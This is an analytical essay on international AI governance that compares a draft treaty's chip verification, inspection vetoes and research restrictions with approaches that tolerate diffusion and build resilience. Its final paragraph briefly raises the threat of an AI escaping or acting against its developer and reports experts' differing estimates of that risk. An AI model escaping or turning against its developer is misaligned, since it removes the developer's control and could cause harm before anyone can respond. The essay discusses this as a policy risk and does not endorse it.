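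Smaller clusters of chips are easier to hide. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100s would be hard to conceal because of its size and power use, and that intelligence agencies can probably find sites with about 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. But by their figures, 1,000 H100s reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, and could do about 30 times that much computation in a year.

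The treaty therefore relies heavily on people disclosing what they know. Inspectors would study sales records and interview the technicians who build and cool data centres, and member states would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Governments would start monitoring the largest sites on the first day and allow two years to find the smallest. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, so official records would be missing some chips from the start.

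A country must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the executive council has approved the inspection by consensus. As long as the council consists of the United States and China, either could veto an inspection on its own territory. To partly make up for this, the draft has both countries gather their own intelligence and lets them act on credible evidence. After a veto, though, the other country would still have to choose between leaving its suspicions unresolved and taking action itself.

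Plan A would tolerate much larger secret projects. If the world had 10 million AI chips, the untracked 1.5 percent would be 150,000. Plan A war-games a covert Chinese programme under a hydroelectric dam and concludes that it would probably fail, partly because tracked chips would outnumber untracked ones by 65 to 1.

Scher and colleagues object that what matters is the absolute number of unmonitored chips. They are right if any superintelligence would be catastrophic, whoever built it. But a state that mainly wants to stay ahead of a rival cares about the ratio, and 65 to 1 would be excellent. Harack (2025) offers some support for both plans in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finding workable ways to verify agreements on AI but expecting severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. Neither a training limit nor a chip register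 depends on such rules.

### The cost to researchers

Under the draft treaty, governments would forbid people to fund, teach or publish banned research. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. It is unclear whether that rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

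Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview these people, follow their careers and place auditors in the organizations where they work. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and much of the know-how is already public. People would still know R1's recipe under a treaty, which could only restrict monitored training runs to techniques on an official list.

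Scher and colleagues write that they are "not excited about the prospect of restricting research." They hope the ban would do negligible harm outside AI, though it might have to be somewhat broad within the field. To the objection that such powers invite authoritarian rule, they reply that the present course could leave superintelligence in the hands of between one and ten people. That is a strong argument for some kind of public control, but governments could still use the new powers for other purposes, so a lot would depend on how narrowly the law defined them.

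Plan A avoids most of this by keeping research open, but open research can also help covert projects. In one *AI 2040* scene, researchers come close to a method that would let an AI learn on the job from small amounts of data. Companies and nonprofits around the world notice at once and argue about it in public. *AI 2040* says the method would be "a huge gift" to any covert project.

Some critics would therefore prefer criminal penalties for sharing dangerous advances. But secrecy would also weaken the plan, because outsiders could no longer judge whether AI development was safe. If only Washington and Beijing knew of a very efficient method, each could use it in secret and suspect the other of doing the same. Openness gives more people a chance to see the danger and press for a ban, though both governments would still be tempted to use the method secretly.

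### Preparing for the spread

Another response is to let capabilities spread but prepare before they do. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued for this in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She wants governments to use it to strengthen society's defences, because trying to hold the capability back indefinitely would require increasingly intrusive controls.

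The five months between Mythos and the first open model that could build complete exploits were such a buffer. A government could make the next one longer without owning the labs, by requiring them to report a dangerous capability when they first find it in an internal model instead of when they launch a product.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think restrictions that keep powerful AI within a few trusted organizations would be hard to enforce, because the knowledge is widespread and costs keep falling. Such restrictions would also concentrate power and make society dependent on a few companies, so that one failure could affect everyone. They prefer resilience, meaning the ability to prevent, withstand and recover from harm wherever it starts. An email filter, for example, can stop a phishing message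 without anyone knowing which model wrote it.

These proposals fit the evidence on diffusion better than a takeover does, at least for hacking. They still work if a Chinese company publishes the next model, and improvements such as patched software remain useful whoever is ahead. They also need less agreement between hostile governments.

The most serious objection is that some attacks may be much cheaper than any defence. Scher and colleagues give biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defenders should eventually win, as with software, attackers may get capable models before hospitals and power companies have repaired their systems. A five-month buffer is short for an organization that replaces its equipment once a decade, and shorter still for developing, testing and manufacturing a vaccine. If AI research speeds up, defenders may still be dealing with one danger when the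 next appears.

A buffer also works only if the first developer can control its own system. If an AI escaped or acted against its developer, the harm could begin before the capability had spread to anyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor think this kind of catastrophe is unlikely because they expect people to adopt AI gradually and keep control of important systems. MIRI thinks it is the most likely result of building superintelligence with current methods. Scher and colleagues also think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be too dangerous to defend against, but they do not demonstrate this. If either danger is real, better defences would have to be combined with limits on what anyone may build.
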